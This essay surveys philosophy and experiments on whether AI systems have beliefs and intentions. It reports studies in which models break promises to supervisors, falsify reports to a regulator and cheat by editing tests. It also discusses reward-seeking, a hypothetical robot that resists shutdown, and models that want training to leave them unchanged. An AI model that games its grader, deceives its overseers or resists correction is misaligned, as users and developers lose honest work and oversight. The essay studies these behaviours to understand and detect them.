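On teleosemantic theories, a machine's states can represent something only if they have the right history. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that the states of some language models have such a history. On their account, a state must carry information about something in the world, and evolution, learning or training must have preserved the state because it carries that information.

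Training seems able to supply functions. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that training keeps the settings that reduce a network's errors, as natural selection keeps traits that help an animal survive. They think it makes no difference that mutations are random while training changes a network in the direction of fewer errors. They seem to be right, at least for teleosemanticists who already accept that learning can confer functions.

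It is much harder to work out *which* functions training supplies. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a program called SmartCredit that gives a loan applicant, Lucie, a credit score of 550. Its programmers trained it on millions of old cases until its scores came close to those given by human assessors. With different data, the same program could have ended up judging people's politics or taste in films, so its training helps explain why 550 is about credit. But suppose the assessors had been unfairly hard on fans of French film. A program that copied their prejudice would have done better in training than one that correctly predicted who would repay. Perhaps, then, 550 represents what an assessor would think of Lucie and not how likely she is to repay.

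*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, makes a similar argument about language models. Developers first *pre-train* a model to predict the next word in a huge body of text, then *fine-tune* it, often by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. The paper concludes that the internal states of a pre-trained model represent which words tend to occur together, and that fine-tuning shifts them towards representing what humans believe.

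Some invented numbers show why pre-training might have this result. Suppose that 70% of the sentences in the training text that begin "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Sydney", which is wrong, and 30% with "Canberra". Training commonly penalises a model by −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. If it gives Sydney a probability of *q*, its average penalty is

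−0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*).

The average penalty is lowest, at about 0.61, when *q* is 0.7. A model that gave Sydney only 5%, because Canberra is the true capital, would have an average penalty of about 2.11. Pre-training would therefore favour the model that matched the text. Raters who know the capital would then reward "Canberra", but if they shared a false belief about something else, they would reward the false answer.

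Cojocariu (2026) raises a related objection in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*. Teleosemantics became credible as an account of animals that have no language and that selection shaped for tasks like feeding and fleeing. Training instead selects language models for producing adequate language, and Cojocariu argues that their connection with the world derives from the human raters.

One reply is that people also rely on others for their connection to many things, such as quarks and ancient cities, which they learn about from books and teachers. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) accepts this comparison, but argues that the real difficulty is whether a model's functions concern things in the world at all. The reply shows that a model's states can carry information about a city such as Canberra, but not that training kept those states *because* they carried it.

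A better reply is that tracking the world may be the best way to predict text. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss Othello-GPT, a language model that Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The researchers then trained a much simpler program, called a *probe*, to read the board position from the model's internal activity. The probe classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of only 1.7%. When the researchers edited the activity to represent a different position, the model's predicted moves changed to match. The model also did equally well on games that began with the one opening move, out of four possible, that was missing from its training games.

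The two cases differ under the rule that content includes only what the least detailed explanation of past success has to mention. Word frequencies are enough to explain a model's success with sentences about Australia's capital. They hardly explain Othello-GPT's success, since there are too many possible games to memorise, so the explanation probably has to mention the board position. A pre-trained model might therefore represent the world on some subjects and word patterns on others. Coelho Mollo and Millière think pre-training alone is most likely to be enough in domains with strict formal rules. Even Othello is a debatable example, because its rules are a kind of grammar for moves and some researchers think the model chooses moves with thousands of narrow rules.

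An internal pattern that matches the world is also not enough to justify attributing intentions to a model. Gurnee and Tegmark found that they could read the positions of cities from the internal activity of the language model Llama-2. But *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that such a match gives a state content only if the model uses the match in a way that explains its success at a task.

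Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that when developers reward accurate answers during fine-tuning, success depends on how the world is. The ICML paper's argument seems stronger where a rater's opinion is the only check, since a false answer that the rater believes earns the same reward as a true one. It has much less force where nobody's opinion decides, as when a computer runs the code a model has written and rewards the model only if the code works. Coelho Mollo and Millière also point to newer models that control robots and are trained on images, language and the robot's movements. Some of these models' internal states persist because they help to choose actions that have the right effect on the world.

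*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) extends the sceptical argument to intentions. It argues that since developers train language models to predict pieces of text from start to finish, any implicit beliefs the models have are about the statistics of text, and any intention they have is to predict the next piece. The same reasoning would seem to imply that animals want only to leave descendants, because natural selection favours whatever leaves more of them. Yet animals want food and warmth. Training to predict text could likewise produce states with more specific functions. Whether it has done so depends on what is inside the model.

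The ICML paper argues that a system can have some abilities that concern the world, at least understanding, without having states directed at the world, so it doesn't conclude that language models are incompetent. The argument is more plausible for understanding than for intention, because an agent that intends to repair a bridge needs some state that concerns the bridge, or at least the bridge that people believe is there.

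### Functions that don't come from training

The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a "Swampman", an exact copy of a person created by accident. Theories that base content on evolutionary history alone imply that Swampman's thoughts are about nothing, because none of his states has a function. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) presents this as a challenge to those theories and recommends Shea's looser account, on which functions can also come from sources other than evolution.

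*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) goes further and drops training history. On this proposal, a chatbot that people use to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, whatever its training rewarded. The function of each internal part is whatever it does that helps the chatbot answer them, even if nobody knows about it. The paper compares this with Roman concrete, which lasts well in seawater because of minerals that form tiny plates. The Romans couldn't have known about the plates, but on this view forming them was still the minerals' function.

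The proposal fits the way engineers look for faults, since they usually want to know why a model fails at its current job. It is less useful for deciding whether a machine has intentions of its own, because it bases the machine's functions on what people intend to do with it. The same model's functions would change if a novelist started using it to invent facts. A thermostat also easily meets the proposal's standard, because its owners use it to keep rooms warm.

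Training history is no better at excluding simple devices. Wojciech Kryszak, a reader who commented on Coelho Mollo and Millière's own account of their paper, objected that engineers also tune the states of an ordinary industrial controller until they guide its behaviour successfully. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept that such a controller represents something, because they hold that a system without a mind can have states with content. But then a history of selection can't be enough for intentions. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) supports this with the more general point that teleosemantics explains what states represent within a system already organised to use them, but not how that organisation arises. The four questions are about that organisation, so knowing a system's history can't replace asking them.

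### Explaining what the machine does

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) defines *interpretationism* as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Interpretationists are not concerned with the system's history or internal organisation.

On a view called *bibliotechnism*, language models are like libraries or photocopiers, in that they pass on what people have written and have no attitudes of their own. Bibliotechnists can explain new sentences without much difficulty. For example, a simple program could take "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and swap in another name to produce "Plato was born in 1564". The result is new and false, but it is meaningful because its words and structure come from things people wrote.

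New names are harder to explain for bibliotechnists, who think a language model's words inherit their meaning from human text. Suppose a model draws an animal with keyboard characters and makes up a name for it. The name seems to refer to the drawing, but no earlier text used it that way, so it can't have inherited its reference. The reference could be explained if the model intended the name to refer to the drawing. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that if interpretationism is true, there is evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. A bibliotechnist might answer that the name refers to nothing until a person reads it and starts using it.

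In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita objects that interpretationism ascribes mental states to artificial systems too freely. Dennett tried to prevent this by requiring that beliefs and desires explain a system better than its physics or design does. That excludes the thermostat, since a wiring diagram predicts everything it does. The game network is harder to exclude, because its opponent can predict it best by assuming that it wants to win and sees the threats on the board, even though it has no goal apart from its habits. An interpretationist could say that this explanation works only in normal play. If the network wanted to do whatever its owner rewarded, it would start to lose when told that losing now counts as success, and it doesn't. An interpretationist who includes such cases in the behaviour to be explained will end up asking something very like the third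 of the four questions.

Dispositionalists, who identify beliefs and desires with dispositions, also require little of a machine's internal organisation. On their theory, the Smallville agent wants the party because its conversations would tend to produce a successful one if its notes were true. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents have beliefs and desires on almost all the theories they consider. They admit that on some of these theories a simple agent trained by reward would have them too.

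### Whether the dispositions are stable

Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious, partly because they start with language models and the chatbots built from them. They argue that language models have robust internal representations, but leave open whether the models have stable dispositions to act.

Goldstein and Levinstein mention agents that write software as a case in favour of attributing intentions to artificial systems. These agents break a large task into parts, write code in many files, run tests and try something else when a plan fails. They often write out a plan and then follow it. Goldstein and Levinstein also describe three complications: users set the agents' goals, each session starts with no memory of earlier ones, and training produces shallow tendencies that depend heavily on the wording of instructions.

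The first of these seems the least important, because a goal that comes from outside can become the agent's own if it plays the right part in what the agent does. No animal chose to be thirsty, and an officer's order can give a soldier an intention that is still the soldier's own. Stored notes largely remove the second complication. Besides, an intention to finish a program by this evening doesn't have to last until next week.

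Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to attributing intentions to a model. If a small change in wording makes a model behave quite differently, it is hard to explain its behaviour by one goal that it pursues in several ways. They suggest two replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Or the model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and its answers might vary only because it doesn't always say what it believes.

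Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, also ties the agent to a thread of conversation and the memory that goes with it. He calls the result a "quasi-agent" with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". This helps with differences between conversations, but not with an agent that drops its plan in the middle of a task because someone rephrased a request. A person who intends to visit her sister on Friday doesn't usually forget it when a friend rephrases a question about her weekend. If she did, she couldn't plan around the visit.

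*Representationalists* hold that beliefs and desires are internal states with particular roles, so for them, whether it is justified to attribute intentions to a model depends on what its internal states do. Goldstein and Levinstein think this will eventually make the question easier to settle, because researchers can inspect and edit everything inside a language model. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a method in which researchers list the typical functions of belief, desire and intention, then classify an internal state by which list it fits. According to the paper, present tools probably cannot do this reliably. The method has another difficulty if Millikan is right that a human intention also functions partly as a belief. Researchers who required a perfect fit with exactly one list might then fail to recognise a human intention.

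### A causal test for intention

Computer scientists have tried to define intention precisely enough to test. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) starts with the example of Alice, who waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome by an act if some other act would be at least as good for the agent if the same outcome were guaranteed.

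In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the insurance is worth 100 to him, the garage is worth 60 and he doesn't care about the car. Burning the garage is then worth 100 − 60 = 40 to him.

| What happens if Bob leaves the garage alone | Worth to Bob | At least as good as burning it (40)? | Did he intend that outcome? |
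|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | no | – |
| he gets the insurance money anyway | 100 | yes | yes |
| Alice's car is destroyed anyway | 0 | no | no |

An agent can also act for several reasons that are each too weak on their own. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to pay less tax, and also ends up on a mailing list. Each of the three benefits is worth 6 to her, the mailing list is worth 0 and the money she gives is worth 8, so giving has a net value of 18 − 8 = 10. If she were guaranteed one benefit without giving, keeping the money would be worth only 6, but with any two guaranteed it would be worth 12, which is more than giving. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest sets of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make the alternative at least as good as the chosen action. Each of the three benefits belongs to such a set, so Alice intends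 all of them. She does not intend to end up on the mailing list, because any set that includes it would work just as well without it.

Under this definition, an agent also intends the means to its goals. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, run the machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it finishes, because it would skip any of these steps if someone guaranteed that step's result. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome in this sense only if its decision can affect the outcome and the outcome can affect how well the agent does.

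The definition of intention has two versions. One uses the agent's own picture of the world, which matters when that picture is wrong. For example, Louis, on his way to kill his uncle, loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. He didn't intend this death, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. The other version uses only how the agent's behaviour changes when its surroundings change. The two versions agree if the agent would do the best thing available after any such change, and changes its behaviour only in order to do better.

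Rats pass a similar test when they stop pressing a lever for food that arrives just as often without pressing. A thermostat seems to fail because its switch responds only to the present temperature, so it will start the boiler even if the sun is certain to warm the room within ten minutes. A game-playing network may also fail if it has never encountered a game in which the win is guaranteed, and in that case its behaviour won't show what its moves were for.

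The test therefore mainly checks whether a machine combines facts with a goal. Ward and colleagues define the intention *with which* an agent acts, which they distinguish from an intention for the future. An agent that constantly changed its plans could pass their test at every moment and still have nothing like the settled commitment that Bratman described. Identifying that commitment requires a separate test of whether the agent takes its decision into account in its other plans.

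### Consciousness and responsibility

Most of these theories allow a machine to have intentions without being conscious. Lederman and Mahowald stress that interpretationists require neither consciousness nor intelligence. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss some exceptions, including a theory that wanting something means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case. On that theory, a machine that felt nothing would have no desires. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel includes conscious experience among the dispositions that make up belief, so for him an unconscious machine could be at most a borderline believer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that if an advanced alien species contacted us, we could know that its members had beliefs and desires while still wondering whether they were conscious. People probably would describe the aliens this way, though someone who thinks belief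 requires experience could call the description premature.

Responsibility depends on more than intention. Bob didn't intend to destroy Alice's car, but he knew that he would, and most people would hold him responsible. An agent can also have intentions without being fully responsible for what it does. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, treats intentional agency as only one of three conditions for free will, which many people regard as necessary for moral responsibility. The agent must also have alternatives to choose from, and its own beliefs, desires and similar states must make the difference to what it does. Someone who steals a watch under a compulsion may intend to take it and still not meet all three conditions. List thinks free will in AI is less far-fetched than people expect, and he would judge a machine by the same three conditions as a person. But if a coffee robot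 pushes away a technician who is trying to switch it off, showing that it intended to do so won't settle whether the robot, its owner or its designers should answer for the technician's injuries.

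## Experiments on beliefs and goals in AI systems

Designers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin, but it learned to run to the right instead. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses this well-known case to show how a system can behave as intended for the wrong reason. As long as the coin was always at the far right, observers could not tell whether the agent wanted the coin or just had a habit of running right.

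Psychologists have the same problem when they study rats, but AI researchers can copy their subject, give each copy different beliefs, and read or edit the copies' internal states.

### What success at many goals implies

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent could behave intelligently just by responding to what it senses. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that this can't be the whole story for an agent that is good at many goals. Their theorem makes three main assumptions:

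- The environment has finitely many states, the agent can get from any of them to any other, and the chances of what follows each act never change.
- The agent sees the whole state, and its choices don't involve chance.
- For every goal of up to *n* steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance.

Let *P* be the true probability that a certain act in one state leads to a certain other state. Someone who knows only what the agent would do for each goal can then work out an estimate of *P* with an error of at most

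√(2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

If *P* is 0.5 and *δ* is 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for goals of 11 steps and 0.075 for goals of 101 steps. Even an agent with only a tenth of the best possible chance of success on goals of 1,001 steps reveals *P* to within 0.071.

In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals. Suppose a lever sometimes produces food. The agent succeeds if it first pulls a chain and then gets food on at most *k* of the next 100 presses, or if it first pushes a button and then gets food on more than *k* of them. If the lever produces food on 30% of presses, a competent agent will push the button when *k* is small and switch to the chain when *k* is near 30, so an observer can infer the 30% rate from the value of *k* at which the agent switches.

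The theorem does not apply to an agent that pursues only immediate results. Its choices show which act is more likely to work at once, but not how likely. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing useful about the probabilities can be inferred from these choices. A competent agent can also be ignorant of rare events. If *P* is 0.01, *δ* is 0.1 and *n* is 101, the possible error is about 0.015, which is larger than *P*.

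In principle, an agent with only undivided signals could satisfy the theorem, because the theorem concerns what the agent's choices reveal, not how it makes them. A huge table with a direct rule for every combination of goal and history would contain all the information about the lever, but the agent couldn't use any of it as a premise. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" has many meanings, and that even a rule for choosing actions can count as containing one implicitly.

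The table's size is the main reason to doubt that a real agent works this way. Even with only 20 possible goal states, there are 20⁵ = 3.2 million sequences of five goals, so training could hardly supply a separate rule for each. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't see everything. This brings it closer to real agents, but an agent could still have information without being able to reason from it.

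### Facts that models learn before they need them

Researchers can test more directly whether a language model uses a stored fact in a new task. In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, they generate thousands of articles, memos and transcripts that treat an invented claim as true, and train the model to predict this text. They then give the model a task to which the claim is relevant.

Højmark and colleagues describe two such studies from 2025. Slocum and colleagues found that the implanted claims worked much like ordinary knowledge. The claims affected tasks only indirectly related to them and survived hostile questioning, and the model's internal representations of them were close to those of real facts. Marks and colleagues implanted claims about what *reward models*, the programs that score a model's answers during training, score highly. The model then began to behave in ways that would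 supposedly earn high scores.

These results are hard to explain with undivided signals, at least when the documents don't show anyone performing the act in question. Training on the documents rewards the model only for predicting text, so if a claim in them later changes how the model writes code, something the model already had must have connected the claim with the act. In this respect the model is like the rats that learned a maze before there was any food in it.

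But a model that has stored a fact may not use it. In early experiments by Højmark and colleagues, models reliably stated the implanted claim when asked but often failed to apply it in tasks. The researchers had to change the training method so that models would recall the claim more readily, and even then models seldom recalled it on some tasks. Adams's well-trained rats showed a similar gap between what they had learned and what they did.

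### Plans inside networks

To act on a stored fact, a system has to combine it with a goal. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for this combination inside a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push may make the puzzle impossible to solve. The network learned only from reward, and its designers had not given it a model of the game or a procedure for searching ahead.

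Bush and colleagues first used probes to find internal states that represent concepts useful for planning. They then followed how a plan formed in those states, and by editing the states they confirmed that the plan affected what the network did. The network seemed to search along several lines in parallel, both forward from the present position and backward from the goal. In training, these plans appeared at the same stage as the network's ability to do better when it had extra time to compute before moving.

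A fixed response to each position would not explain why extra time helps the network or why editing its plan changes what it does. So "model-free" describes how the network learned, but is a poor guide to what it learned to do. Its plans also have the two roles that Millikan gives to human intentions, because researchers can read from them what the network is going to do, and they help cause it to act that way. But the network has only had one goal. Nobody has shown that it could use its information about boxes for another goal, such as losing on purpose, so its planning may be another of Hurley's islands of practical rationality.

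Language models also prepare for words they have not yet written. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by Anthropic. They had it complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, words that rhyme with "grab it" were already active inside the model at the line break, and it wrote the second line to end with "rabbit".

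*What's the plan?* (2026) set out to test this finding more widely because it rested on a single example, a limitation the researchers raise on their project's page at Manifund, a funding site. The paper reports that, across many models, altering a model's internal activity could change which rhyme it produced or how it answered a question. The researchers also point out that rhyming doesn't require much planning, since much simpler programs have written passable verse.

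An undivided signal could explain how the model chooses the rhyme. The model was trained on a lot of verse, and "grab it" may activate "rabbit" as directly as a fly activates a frog's tongue. Writing the line that ends in "rabbit" is less like a reflex, because many different lines could lead to that word and the model has to write one that makes sense. On Ward's account, a state that can reach one outcome by different routes is a directive representation. The rhyme study is therefore fairly good evidence that language models have such states, but it provides little evidence about whether they combine separate facts and goals.

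### Consistent choices

To measure language models' preferences, Mazeika and colleagues had them choose between pairs of outcomes in *Utility Engineering* (2025), then checked how well a single ranking could account for all of a model's choices. If a model prefers A to B and B to C, for example, it should also prefer A to C. They found that more capable models have more coherent values in this sense, and concluded that value systems emerge in models without anyone putting them there.

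Consistency is weak evidence of desires, though. A model-free controller could be perfectly consistent while having preferences only in Spurrett's narrow sense. Undivided signals could therefore produce the same consistency if their strengths stayed the same from one question to the next.

The method also has weaknesses as a questionnaire. A forced choice produces an answer whether or not the model has any preference, and Goldstein and Levinstein's worry that models' tendencies depend on the wording of instructions applies here too. And a model that ranks saving a forest above repairing a bridge might not try to save the forest when it has the chance.

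The paper proposes changing models' values as well as measuring them, which suggests a better test. Researchers could alter one part of a model's ranking and then give the model tasks it was not trained on. If the model chose new means to suit the new ranking while its factual answers stayed the same, it would be much harder to deny that the ranking worked as a goal.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

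Højmark and colleagues, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed beliefs instead. Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic *grader* scores the model's work. A model might come to do what it thinks the grader rewards rather than what its users or developers want. Højmark and colleagues call this *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect because what the model thinks the grader rewards is usually also what its users or developers want.

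Their test has three steps:

1. Make two copies of a model.
2. Train one copy on documents in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. Train the other copy on documents that reverse these preferences.
3. Give both copies the same programming tasks and compare the styles they use.

One of the style choices was between two equally correct ways of building a list in the programming language Python, a compact "comprehension" and a longer "loop". Each side had about 4,600 documents describing its preferences, none of which showed an AI model acting on them.

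An earlier version of the test described only one side's preferences, and it didn't work. A model that learned the grader liked comprehensions might infer that users liked them too, and use them for the users' sake. Giving the two sides opposing preferences removes this ambiguity.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues took an open model, gpt-oss-120b, and trained versions of it to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. If a model combines what it believes with what it wants, it should behave like this:

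| Trained to please | Grader likes comprehensions, users like loops | Grader likes loops, users like comprehensions |
|---|---|---|
| the grader | comprehensions | loops |
| users | loops | comprehensions |

This experiment has the same structure as the clearing game, with the documents replacing the layout and the trained goal replacing hunger or thirst. On short programming tasks, each version followed the preferences of whichever party it had learned to please. The grader-pleasing version used comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when it believed the grader liked them. On three other sets of tasks, however, the user-pleasing version slightly favoured the grader's preferences. The original model had done so too, and this version seems to have learned its new goal least well.

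A fixed preference for a style could not produce the pattern in the table. The models needed something like the rule "do what this party likes" and had to apply it to a fact they learned afterwards. Højmark and colleagues caution that so little training probably gave the models superficial tendencies rather than deep preferences.

They then tested four checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. Besides the grader, users and leadership, they included invented European laws about code, which they expected to have little effect on the models. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three choices of style and two directions.

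On average across 14 sets of tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against every other party. The results changed much less when neither party was the grader, so the models had not simply become more responsive to documents about what someone wants. The trend towards the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

The most striking result came from a test of honesty. Two copies of a model each had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then finish their task only by breaking the promise. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise in about 300 attempts.

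| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants tasks finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference in belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 for the early checkpoint and by nearly 70 for the late one. The result was similar in a second task, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying reports to a regulator.

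Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed the late model's behaviour. There is no sign that the other set of documents taught it to lie, since it broke its promise about as often before it read them. The early checkpoint broke its promise less often after either set, perhaps because both discuss honesty so much, so only the difference between the two copies is informative.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks, and that had learned to cheat by editing the tests of their code. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b favoured the grader by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the figure rose from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so a narrow habit of editing them can't explain the rise.

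All the evidence about how reward-seeking grows in ordinary training comes from a single run, and most of the tasks were short. The first attempt to repeat the result elsewhere, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), did not find the effect. It applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. Perhaps Olmo's training didn't make it seek reward, but Højmark and colleagues warn that a negative result on a new model could just mean that the method needs more adjustment. They had to adjust their own documents and training many times to get reliable results.

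### How far the comparison with rats goes

The promise experiment closely resembles outcome devaluation. In both, the experimenter makes a change outside the task, then tests the subject without feedback and compares it with a subject given a different change.

However, the rat experiment changes the value of the food, whereas the model experiment changes the information. If the model wants the grader's approval, it presumably still wants it after reading the documents, but it now believes that something else will earn it.

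This is more like swapping the foods between the red and blue rooms, where only the model-based controller chose correctly. By that comparison, the late checkpoint did something quite demanding. It seems to have combined "the grader rewards honesty" with a motive to get rewarded, linking the two through the grader's reward. But the experiment doesn't change the motive, so it doesn't establish that the model represents approval as a goal. Like Dickinson's rats on Papineau's account, the model might have only a disposition, in this case to do whatever it believes will score well.

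A closer counterpart to devaluation would leave the model's beliefs about the grader's tastes intact but make the grader's approval worthless. Researchers could implant the belief that this grader's scores no longer affect anything. A model that sought approval only to protect itself from retraining should then stop seeking it, while one that wanted approval for its own sake might continue. Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking deliberately covers both kinds of model. They come closest to changing a goal by training versions of the model to please different parties.

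Fine-tuning is also a less precise intervention than making a rat ill. It changes the same connections that store the model's habits, so it could create a new habit directly. The documents mention graders and comprehensions together thousands of times. If the model also associates code with graders, seeing code might lead it to produce comprehensions through a chain of associations, without any goal. Brogden's dogs may have linked the bell and the light to their response in the same way.

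Some of the late checkpoint's written reasoning counts against this explanation. In one attempt, the model wrote out a practical inference. It recalled that leadership considers any broken commitment a failure, noted that its work is usually graded on whether the tests pass, and decided to make the promise and break it. But Højmark and colleagues chose this example for its clarity, and they acknowledge that a model's written reasoning often doesn't match what it does.

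Some evidence also comes from models' internal states. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Fable 5 has internal states that represent graders. When researchers suppressed these states, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. The states therefore affect the model's behavior, though they could also be links in an associative chain.

Researchers could help separate the two explanations by asking the model that believes graders like comprehensions to write code that a grader would mark down. The model should write loops if the belief is a separate premise, but comprehensions if the thought of a grader merely triggers them.

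Language models can also recognise when they are being tested, which rats presumably can't. Højmark and colleagues found that one model chose what users preferred because it expected graders to reward that choice, and another treated the mention of a grader's preference as a trap. Partly to avoid this problem, the researchers taught the models these preferences through documents instead of stating them in the instructions. The problem may return if future models notice that someone has implanted a belief.

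### Why varied training might favour general strategies

Reinforcement learning could make a model care about graders, but it could just as well produce a collection of undivided responses. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes an example of such a response: if the trash detector is active near the centre of view, grab the trash. Training strengthens this pattern because it leads to reward, but the pattern, like the frog's response to a fly, needs no representation of reward.

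The article *Physics of RL* presents a simple mathematical model of such training and compares local tricks of this kind with reasoning about reward. Its equations resemble the replicator dynamics of the signalling games, except that an AI model also gets better at an approach as it uses it more. The AI model can also apply what it learns in one environment to others.

Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts in training, spread evenly over its environments. A local trick helps in only one environment, while a tenth of what the model learns about pleasing graders carries over to every other environment. With ten environments, each local trick could get 1,000 attempts' worth of practice, and reasoning about graders could get 1,000 + 0.1 × 9,000 = 1,900 in each environment. With 1,000 environments, the figures are 10 and 10 + 0.1 × 9,990 = 1,009. So reasoning about graders goes from getting about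 twice as much practice as a local trick to getting about 100 times as much, although the total amount of training hasn't changed.

In the simulations behind *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking could win even when it started out very rare, provided that training was varied enough, thinking about reward helped on average, and this habit carried over to new environments at least as well as local skills did. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, develops a more general framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on real language models. It also predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across environments. This resembles the argument that complex environments favour flexible animals, but it concerns which strategy wins during one system's training rather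 than over generations.

The argument doesn't establish that a general strategy would be a reward-seeking one. One reader of *Physics of RL* objected that arithmetic also carries over from task to task but has nothing to do with reward. Varied training might equally favour a disposition to work out what the user wants. The simple model also ignores how hard a strategy is to learn, and assumes that getting better at a task directly doesn't help an AI system that reasons about reward. Its author expects the details to be wrong and proposes experiments to test the assumptions one at a time.

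Even a model whose strategy involves the grader may not be seeking reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that training would favour reward-seeking and other related motives equally, because they all lead to behaviour that training reinforces. For instance, a model might want a high score, or it might want training to leave it unchanged. Both motives would lead it to please the grader, so they would produce the same results in Højmark and colleagues' experiments.
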